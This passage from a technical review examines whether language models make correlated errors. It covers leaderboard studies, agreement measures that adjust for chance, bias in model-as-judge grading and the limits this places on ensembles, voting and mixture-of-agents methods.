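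The study also tested the platonic hypothesis's claim that better networks are more alike. With damage at 5%, language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision model DINOv2, but this relationship disappeared at 25%. The relationship also varied across real data sets. For pictures of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, which carry the same information, the correlation between performance and similarity was 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the sound networks. For videos labelled for emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm, in which words, faces and voices each add information, correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Deeper encoders did better on the artificial tasks at every level of uniqueness, so improvement with size appears to be general, while convergence depends on the data.

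This result would be expected from the PMI derivation when observations are no longer one-to-one. It is evidence against shared architecture as the full explanation, because similarity in the artificial experiments changed with the information while the range of encoder designs stayed the same. Shared training items could still be a cause in large models, since Tjandrasuwita and colleagues always drew their two inputs from the same underlying examples.

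Separating the causes properly would require pairs of large networks that have different architectures and no training items in common but learn about the same subjects, and nobody has such pairs. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that training data cannot be completely independent at the scale of current models. It instead compares vision models with language models, and MAE, which was trained on ImageNet, with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web. Shared structure appears in both comparisons, so duplicated training items are unlikely to explain all of it. But ImageNet's pictures also came from the web, so it remains an open question how much of the similarity comes from the world and how much from the part of it that people put online.

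## Whether similar models make the same mistakes

Agreement on correct answers mostly reflects competence, so it is very weak evidence that two language models are similar. Two models that score full marks on a history exam agree on every question because each question has only one right answer. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will still be right on 81% of questions. Wrong answers are more informative because there are usually several to choose from, and a model's accuracy doesn't determine which questions it gets wrong or which wrong answer it gives.

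Shared errors are a kind of functional similarity, so researchers measure them from models' outputs. They use error correlation, which is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same questions, or in the same way, beyond some baseline. Much of the disagreement about shared errors is about which baseline to use.

### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, each of which gives many models the same questions. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

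When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

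Some of these pairs are not independently trained. One of Meta's Llama models and a version of it that also accepts images chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two, but agreement this close suggests a connection.

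A regression then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts agreement of about 74% for two HELM models from different developers that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, compared with 60% for an average pair. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raises agreement by only about five points. So more accurate models share more of their errors even when they come from different companies, which resembles the claim that representations converge as models improve.

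### A score that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem at about the same time in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure. They started from error consistency, a score that Geirhos and colleagues (2020) developed for image classifiers. It measures whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions more often than their accuracies would predict. But it counts any question that both models miss as an agreement, even if they chose different wrong options.

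The new score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, counts different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over a question's options. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

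c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · m

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong answers if every wrong option is equally likely. The score is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

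κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, suppose two models each answer eight of ten four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Then c_exp = 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65.

| Where the two models go wrong | Answers in common | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two questions, same wrong options | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Same two questions, different wrong options | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.42 |
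| Different questions | 6 of 10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy to see how CAPA changes with capability. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group, which limits the influence of models trained from one another. CAPA rose with accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and within individual subjects in each. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. A preliminary look at Mamba, a design that differs from the Transformer, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

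CAPA scores can depend on how certain the models are, which could contribute to the trend. Two identical models get a score of 0 if they always give the correct option a probability of 0.5 and divide the rest equally among the wrong ones. If stronger models are more certain, their scores could rise for that reason alone. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so certainty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

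### Effects on judging, hiring and training

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and shared errors distort the grades. In the judging study by Kim and colleagues, the judge's own answers served as the answer key. The accuracy it assigned to another model was therefore too high or too low by

(share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

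Suppose a judge grades a weaker model's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the weaker model answers 50 correctly, including 5 that the judge gets wrong. Both models are wrong on 15 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 5 of these, the judge marks 5 wrong answers correct, which offsets the 5 correct answers it marks wrong, and the weaker model gets its true score of 50. If they choose the same wrong option on 9, the weaker model scores 54. On the leaderboards, judges generally overrated weaker models, particularly related ones, and underrated stronger ones.

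Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which nine judges read free-text answers from other models and marked each one right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between marks and CAPA averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. The largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the same questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues compare this to affinity bias, the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation may be enough, since a judge that would make the same mistake itself is likely to mark it correct.

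Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 language models' ratings of 60 résumés for 30 jobs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. If all 20 firms ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, 75% would get no interviews, so the 20% measures how similar the firms' decisions were, not how many were mistaken.

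Similar decisions had mixed effects once each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one model. They did best with the latest model from each of several developers. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because anyone who received an offer tended to receive several. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

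Differences between models can also be useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from the answers of a smaller one already trained for the task, and often outperforms it. Goel and colleagues trained 12 such pairs on 15 tasks. The students improved more when their errors had less in common with the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Most of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and it fell to −0.35 after controlling for them.

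The students started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 points. Training them on the correct answers gained 11.2 points, which researchers had treated as the upper limit. But the weak teachers got some questions right that even the students trained on correct answers got wrong. On those questions, the students trained by the teachers were right 42.2% of the time. Combining the knowledge of both models would have gained 14.1 points.

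### Hard questions and tempting answers

The comparison with random wrong answers assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, and they usually aren't. A quiz might ask whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney, Perth or Hobart. Most people who get this wrong say Sydney. If 75% of wrong answers are Sydney, 15% are Perth and 10% are Hobart, two unrelated quiz-takers who are both wrong will agree just under 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). If the wrong answers to every question on HELM were split this way, the unequal appeal of the options could by itself produce the average that Kim and colleagues found.

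In the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by one attractive option. But such an option would also mislead many law students, so the 87% doesn't show that the misconceptions are peculiar to models.

Variation in question difficulty causes a similar problem. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each has an accuracy of 70%, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. Both are actually wrong on about 15%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30, only because hard questions are hard for both.

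Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with difficulty in the baseline. (Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech is an author of both this paper and the original study.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which here estimates the chance that model j is correct on item i as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as its own item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or rejecting a wrong one. The baseline could therefore account for tempting options as well as hard questions. They then correlated what was left over, the differences between each model's actual and predicted results.

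The leftover correlations were high, much as in the two earlier studies, when the baseline treated all items as equally difficult. Letting item difficulty vary reduced the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not establish that the models err independently, as a second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, whose errors one would expect to be related, the correlations nearly disappeared. As they added other developers' models, correlations among the same OpenAI models reappeared. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' errors. If every model in the sample has picked up the same false claim, the method treats the question as hard, and it can detect the shared mistake only if other models answer correctly.

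Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement don't count as monoculture, and they can't settle that with a statistical test. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models formed two clusters that matched developer and model family better than strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture there. They consider the question open for HELM.

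Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason why better models share more errors. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may choose those answers more often. For example, if a question asks for Australia's capital and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart, a strong model that has ruled out Perth and Hobart can only be wrong by answering Sydney.

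Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 of every 100 questions, and good models agree on the correct answers to those questions. For a model that scores 50%, these are at most 3 of its 50 apparent errors, but for one that scores 90%, they could be 3 of 10. The apparent errors of good models would then agree more, partly because some of them are correct answers that the key marks wrong.

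The raw rate of shared errors is the relevant measure for someone who checks an answer by asking several models. If three models all answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, that person gets the wrong answer whatever the reason. But the raw rate is weak evidence that models are converging on a common way of processing information, because unrelated models would also tend to fail on hard or misleading questions.

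### Forecasts and numerical estimates

The baseline matters even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between models, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

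But these errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. When an event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0 is too high. For two forecasters whose forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation between errors is

r = q(1 − q) / (q(1 − q) + s²)

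where q is the share of events that happen and s is the standard deviation of each forecaster's forecasts. If half the events happen and the forecasts scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.2, r = 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86. That is higher than any of the correlations between the three models.

The baseline for these models should probably be lower than 0.86, because they have some forecasting skill. If forecasts average 0.4 higher for events that happen than for events that don't, with the same scatter around each average, the baseline falls to about 0.69. The three models might therefore share errors beyond the baseline, but the reported correlations can't show whether they do. Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, which removes the effect of leaked answers but not of the shared outcome. The comparison with human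 forecasters can't show it either, because the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research, not from people answering these questions. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings have a similar weakness. Each model's error was its rating minus a human rating, and the errors of an average pair of models had a correlation of about 0.65. If the human rater was too harsh on an applicant, both models appear too generous.

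Spiro's other results give firmer but more modest evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also suggests that the models inherited their biases from people, because their biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. This correlation rests on only five data points, and the human and model biases were again calculated by subtracting much the same outcomes. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release, though the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

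*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) deals with the shared target more carefully. It tests 15 small language models on Fermi estimation, which means roughly guessing quantities that are hard to look up. Between pairs of models, the average errors on each item had a raw correlation of 0.83. Some of this came from a few items with extreme true values and from a general relation between the error and the size of the true value. After removing that relation, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69, so it isn't just an arithmetical artefact. Mistakes in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause either, since removing the suspect items, about 5.5% of the total, made little difference. These models tend to err in the same direction on the same quantities, whether or not they come from the same family, though people might well misjudge those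 quantities too.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the models on the two leaderboards date from 2024 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges picking the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the judges matched the reference choice 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With only two options, a tempting wrong answer can't inflate agreement as it does on HELM.

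Five older open-weight models, tested in the same way, were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. The errors of new and old models were almost uncorrelated, at 0.07. Training the weaker models further with a method that rewards good judgements slightly reduced the correlation among their errors, so that kind of training doesn't explain the difference.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, using the weaker models' results to measure how hard each pair was. The average correlation between frontier models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But this adjustment could hardly have made a difference, because the weaker models' errors have almost no relation to those of the frontier models and so are a poor measure of which pairs are hard for them. Jo and colleagues' warning about the choice of models applies here too.

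Errors in the reference choices could also raise the correlation considerably for judges this accurate. If 4% of the references were wrong, and each judge also made independent errors on 4% of pairs, the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the references had little effect, but they tested weaker models, for which a few bad references matter much less. The result of 0.56 is striking for models from three companies, but it isn't yet clear how much of it comes from actual mistakes by the judges.

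*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without adjusting for question difficulty. *Hidden Clones* (2026) did the same for 17 models that answer questions about images. Adjusting would matter less when comparing pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, because both kinds of pairs faced the same questions.

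| Study and task | Correlation within a family or developer | Correlation across them |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, several benchmarks together | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Models in the same family usually have slightly more correlated errors, but most of the correlation remains when the models come from different developers. One would expect this if the main causes were the questions themselves or training data that all developers share, and these correlations can't distinguish between the two.

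Chen also gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 open-ended mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%, so a few problems seem to be hard for all the models in a way that pairwise correlations don't capture. On graduate-level science questions in free-response form, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Joint failure was rarer when the same questions had options, probably because in a large group some model will usually pick the right one even by guessing. Chen's measure records only whether models failed, not whether they made the same mistake.

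### Open-ended answers

Many requests, such as for a poem or a list of uses for a brick, have no correct answer, so researchers can compare models only with each other or with people. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Jiang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of sameness an "Artificial Hivemind" in the title of their paper.

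Models could become alike in this way without learning anything unusual in common. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a single model's output is less varied than the data it learned from, for both text and code. Suppose that when people are asked for a metaphor for memory, 20% choose a library and the rest all choose different things. Two people will then agree about 4% of the time. If two models learn this distribution but exaggerate the favourite, choosing a library 80% of the time, they will agree at least 64% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that this narrowing is worse in models trained on human feedback, and that changing the prompt or the randomness of the output does not fix it.

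Agreement can also depend on a model's instructions. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models chose answers on 12 topics with instructions to simply pick an answer, match another player's answer, or differ from it. When told to match, models agreed 53% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. Agreement fell for all but one pair of models when they were told to differ, but pairs that agreed more when simply picking also tended to agree more in this condition. The instructions therefore only partly overcame the models' shared tendencies.

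These results show functional similarity but not shared error, since two models that both compare memory to a library haven't made a mistake. Jo and colleagues point out that the human comparison also depends on the people chosen, since poets would set a different standard from ten-year-olds.

### Whether similar representations predict shared errors

Representational similarity and shared errors both seem to rise with capability, at least on some measures, but this does not show that one causes the other. Both could rise with capability without being closely related, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. Kim and colleagues suggest that the matching layers and translatable embeddings found in other studies might explain why models make the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues raise a similar possibility, but neither group measured representations.

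A direct test would check whether pairs of models with more similar representations also share more errors, after allowing for accuracy, problem difficulty and common developers. *Convergence Without Understanding* comes closest to this. Besides the comparison of trained and untrained networks described earlier, it examined the representations of 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, with two larger models as a check.

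The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The paper also grouped the problems by the answers each pair of models gave.

| Problems on which the two models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 0.906 |
| Give different answers | 0.951 |
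| Are both right | 0.897 |
| Are both wrong | 0.959 |
| Differ, with one right and one wrong | 0.935 |

The first number was lower than the second, the opposite of what one would expect if similar representations led to similar answers. The paper's explanation is that on hard problems a model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the text, is spread more evenly. Different models then produce similar summaries of the problem that are too unspecific to determine an answer. In six models, attention was more evenly spread on the problems that fewer models solved, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

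These CKA values may be inflated, because each comes from a subset of the problems, and Gröger and colleagues showed that chance raises CKA when layers are wide and inputs are few. The CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved is weak evidence of similarity for this reason. Group sizes in the table also vary from pair to pair, which could explain part of the difference between same and different answers. The difference between hard and easy problems is more reliable, because the two groups are similar in size and the mutual nearest-neighbour score also shows it (0.645 against 0.584). But it reverses in mathematics, where models were more alike on the problems they solved, and it almost disappears in common-sense questions.

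The paper also proposes that models represent a problem similarly until they start to settle on an answer, and then diverge. It places the boundary at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If this is correct, models could represent a question in nearly the same way and still make different mistakes. However, the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Wolfram and Schein, using ordinary web text and a different similarity measure, found late layers about as similar across models as early ones.

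In another experiment, a classifier trained to predict one model's errors from its vectors was right 66% of the time when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common result would have been right 62.9% of the time, so little information about correctness carried over. Removing the relevant directions from a model's vectors changed only 1.5% of its answers in one test and 5.5% in another, so whatever information the models share about correctness seems to have little effect on their answers.

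The paper concludes that choosing models with dissimilar representations is a poor way to get diverse errors. That may be right, but the conclusion is about pairs of models, and the paper's main comparisons are between kinds of problem. All pairs tend to have the most similar representations on the problems they fail, but pairs with more similar representations overall could still share more errors than other pairs. The 14 models form 91 pairs, enough for at least a rough test of this, but the paper doesn't report one. It does cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that representational and functional similarity can be completely unrelated in deep linear networks, but the strength of the link in the language models people actually use has not been measured.

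## How much diversity separate training runs can buy

Shared errors reduce what each extra model adds to a group, and some simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### The ceiling on an average

Suppose N models each estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. Each model's errors average zero over many questions and have variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The group's error is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance contains N terms of size s², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair of models:

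variance = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² (r + (1 − r)/N)

The part (1 − r)/N shrinks as models join the group, but the part r stays. Since N independent models would have a variance of s²/N, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent models. This number never exceeds 1/r, however large the group. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for answers that are simply right or wrong, where s² is p(1 − p) for models with accuracy p.

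| Error correlation r | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 among three frontier judges. At that correlation, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.8.

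The formula assumes that the models are equally good, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their predictions are simply averaged. It also covers only the scatter in the errors. If every model overestimates demand by 10%, so does their average. Hossain and colleagues warn that the ceiling isn't a general bound when correlations differ between pairs. Adding a model whose errors are only weakly correlated with the others' lowers the average r and so raises the ceiling. The limit of 1/r therefore applies to adding more models of the same sort.

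### Five models and a vote

Voting follows this arithmetic only loosely. Take five models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Now suppose the models share a blind spot, a 10% of questions that all five get wrong. To keep each model at 80%, let each err independently on one in nine of the remaining questions. The majority then errs on about 1.15% of those, so its overall error rate is

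0.1 + 0.9 · 0.0115 ≈ 0.11

A vote among models that share a blind spot still helps, since one model alone errs on 20% of questions, but the vote errs almost twice as often as a vote among independent models. Even with a thousand models that share the same blind spot, the vote would err on 10% of questions.

The correlation in this example is 0.44. A different pattern of errors can have a lower correlation but produce a worse vote, as in the last row below.

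| How the models err (each is 80% accurate) | r | Five-model vote is wrong | Vote of a very large group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every question | 0 | 5.8% | 0% |
| All wrong on a tenth of questions, independently on the rest | 0.44 | 11.0% | 10% |
| Never on half the questions, independently 40% of the time on the other half | 0.25 | 15.9% | 0% |

A majority vote among very many models is wrong only on questions that a typical model gets wrong more than half the time. If half the questions are difficult but a typical model still usually gets them right, a vote among enough models will get every question right. Adding models doesn't help with blind spots, questions that a typical model usually gets wrong.

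*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out the limit for a smoother case. Each model's performance on a question depends on a hidden bell-shaped quantity, and the model errs when the quantity falls below a threshold. The quantities for any two models have correlation ρ. For models with accuracy α, the error rate of a very large group approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. With 80% accuracy, this gives about 3% when ρ is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.5 and 17% when it is 0.8. (The errors themselves are less correlated than the hidden quantities, so these values of ρ are not directly comparable with r.)

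A shared blind spot does far more damage when a group needs only one success than when it needs a majority. If five models review some code and a bug counts as caught when any of them notices it, five independent reviewers who each catch 80% of bugs miss only 0.03%. With the shared blind spot they miss 10%, over 300 times as many, whereas the blind spot less than doubled the error rate of majority voting. Job applicants who need only one offer are in the same position as the code reviewers, as in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues.

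### Copies, seeds, designs and data

Combining copies of one model adds nothing if they always give the same answer. But language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so one model can give several answers to a question. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open-weight models on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average, and a majority vote among nine answers from the same model was right 84.8% of the time. Voting removes some of the randomness, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

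Training networks from different random starts gives more variety than making variants of one trained network. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from different random starts. They also made variants of a single trained classifier, for example by switching off random units or moving its weights in a random direction. They measured diversity as the share of images on which two classifiers gave different labels, divided by the error rate of the variant, since less accurate networks can disagree more. New random starts combined diversity and accuracy better than any of the four ways of making variants. Their advantage was larger on harder data and with more powerful networks.

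Kornblith and colleagues found that changing only the seed makes little difference to whole layers on the measures they tested. Together with Fort and colleagues' result, this suggests that networks can have much the same internal geometry and still make usefully different mistakes. The comparison is indirect because the two groups measured different networks.

Each new seed requires a full training run. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), groups of five networks are common, and larger groups bring diminishing returns.

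Changing how image models are trained decorrelates their errors further. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with other classifiers. For the main comparison, they kept only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that a pair couldn't do better just because one of its models was more accurate. They counted the images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. This count was lowest when the two models differed only in seed. It rose with changes to training settings, then to architecture, then to training objective, and was highest with different training data.

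Accuracy followed the same order. ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone, and ALIGN, a model that Google trained on images and text from the web, scored 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. Disagreement produces such a gain only if the combination can pick out the correct answer. Here it favoured the more confident model's answer, and confidence helped indicate which model was right. CLIP, for example, did better on images of human-made things and ResNet-50 did better on nature, and each was usually more confident than the other on the images that only it got right. Two networks that differed only in seed did not specialise in different kinds of images.

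Even much weaker partners could help. A model with 82.9% accuracy reached 86.7% when combined only with models of at most 77.4%.

These results don't quite isolate the effect of data. The pairs with the least similar errors usually differed in both data and objective, and the models in the data category were trained on far larger datasets. The models are also five years old and classify images, so the gains may differ in size for language models.

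### Models from different developers

Models from different developers usually have different seeds, somewhat different designs and partly different training data, so one might expect a panel from several companies to be quite diverse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

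The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. A calculation that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same result. Removing six of the nine judges, one at a time, raised the panel's accuracy. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, which fits the small differences between families in the previous section.

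| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, main data set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Implication, another source of sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can tell which judge is best without an answer key. A more worrying result is that all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in the main data set and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but the correlation was 0.44 on the last task, which has a fixed answer key.

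### Mixing language models at equal accuracy

In 2024, combining different language models looked very promising. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a method in which several models answer a request and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers into one. Using only open models, the method outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions.

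*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this success came from mixing models by replacing the answers of six different models with six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. Mixing models can therefore lower the score, but this comparison doesn't show that diversity is useless, because the mixed group also contained much worse answers. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, and the other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9%.

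A closer test used Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost equally accurate on MMLU. Qwen was the aggregator throughout.

| Answers combined | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None (one Qwen answer) | 66.2% |
| None (one Llama answer) | 66.4% |
| Six from Qwen | 69.0% |
| Three from each | 70.7% |
| Six from Llama | 71.3% |

The mixed group scored between the two single-model groups, slightly above their midpoint of 70.1%. On this evidence, repeated answers add several points and a second model adds little more. However, the highest-scoring group also involved two models, because Qwen combined Llama's answers. The group in which Qwen combined its own answers was the only one to use a single model throughout, and it gained least. Li and colleagues count the Llama group as a single-model success, but it could equally count as evidence for mixing.

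Their other results suggest that diversity helps if quality doesn't fall. Adding answers from Llama to 30 combined answers from Qwen raised accuracy by about two percentage points, but adding answers from a model about five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Across about 70 groups on each of three benchmarks, the quality and diversity of the answers both predicted a group's accuracy, but a typical change in quality mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical change in diversity.

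The variance formula, adapted to unequal models, shows why quality matters so much. If the better of two models has a typical error of 1 and the other has a typical error of k, their plain average has a variance of (1 + k² + 2rk)/4. This beats the better model alone only if

k² + 2rk < 3

If two models' errors are independent, averaging their outputs beats using the stronger model alone as long as the weaker model's typical error is less than 73% larger. That limit falls to 30% when the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, and to 11% at r = 0.8. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of adding a second model and also narrow the range of models worth adding. A weighted average tolerates a larger gap, but it requires knowing the right weights.

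*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports an extreme case, in which a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The 98.4% is therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know nearly all the answers, or that a better way of combining their answers could recover such knowledge.

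### Voting and debate

Different models might gain more from discussion than from voting, since one model could explain another's mistakes. In multi-agent debate, each model answers independently, reads the others' answers and then revises its own, usually over several rounds.

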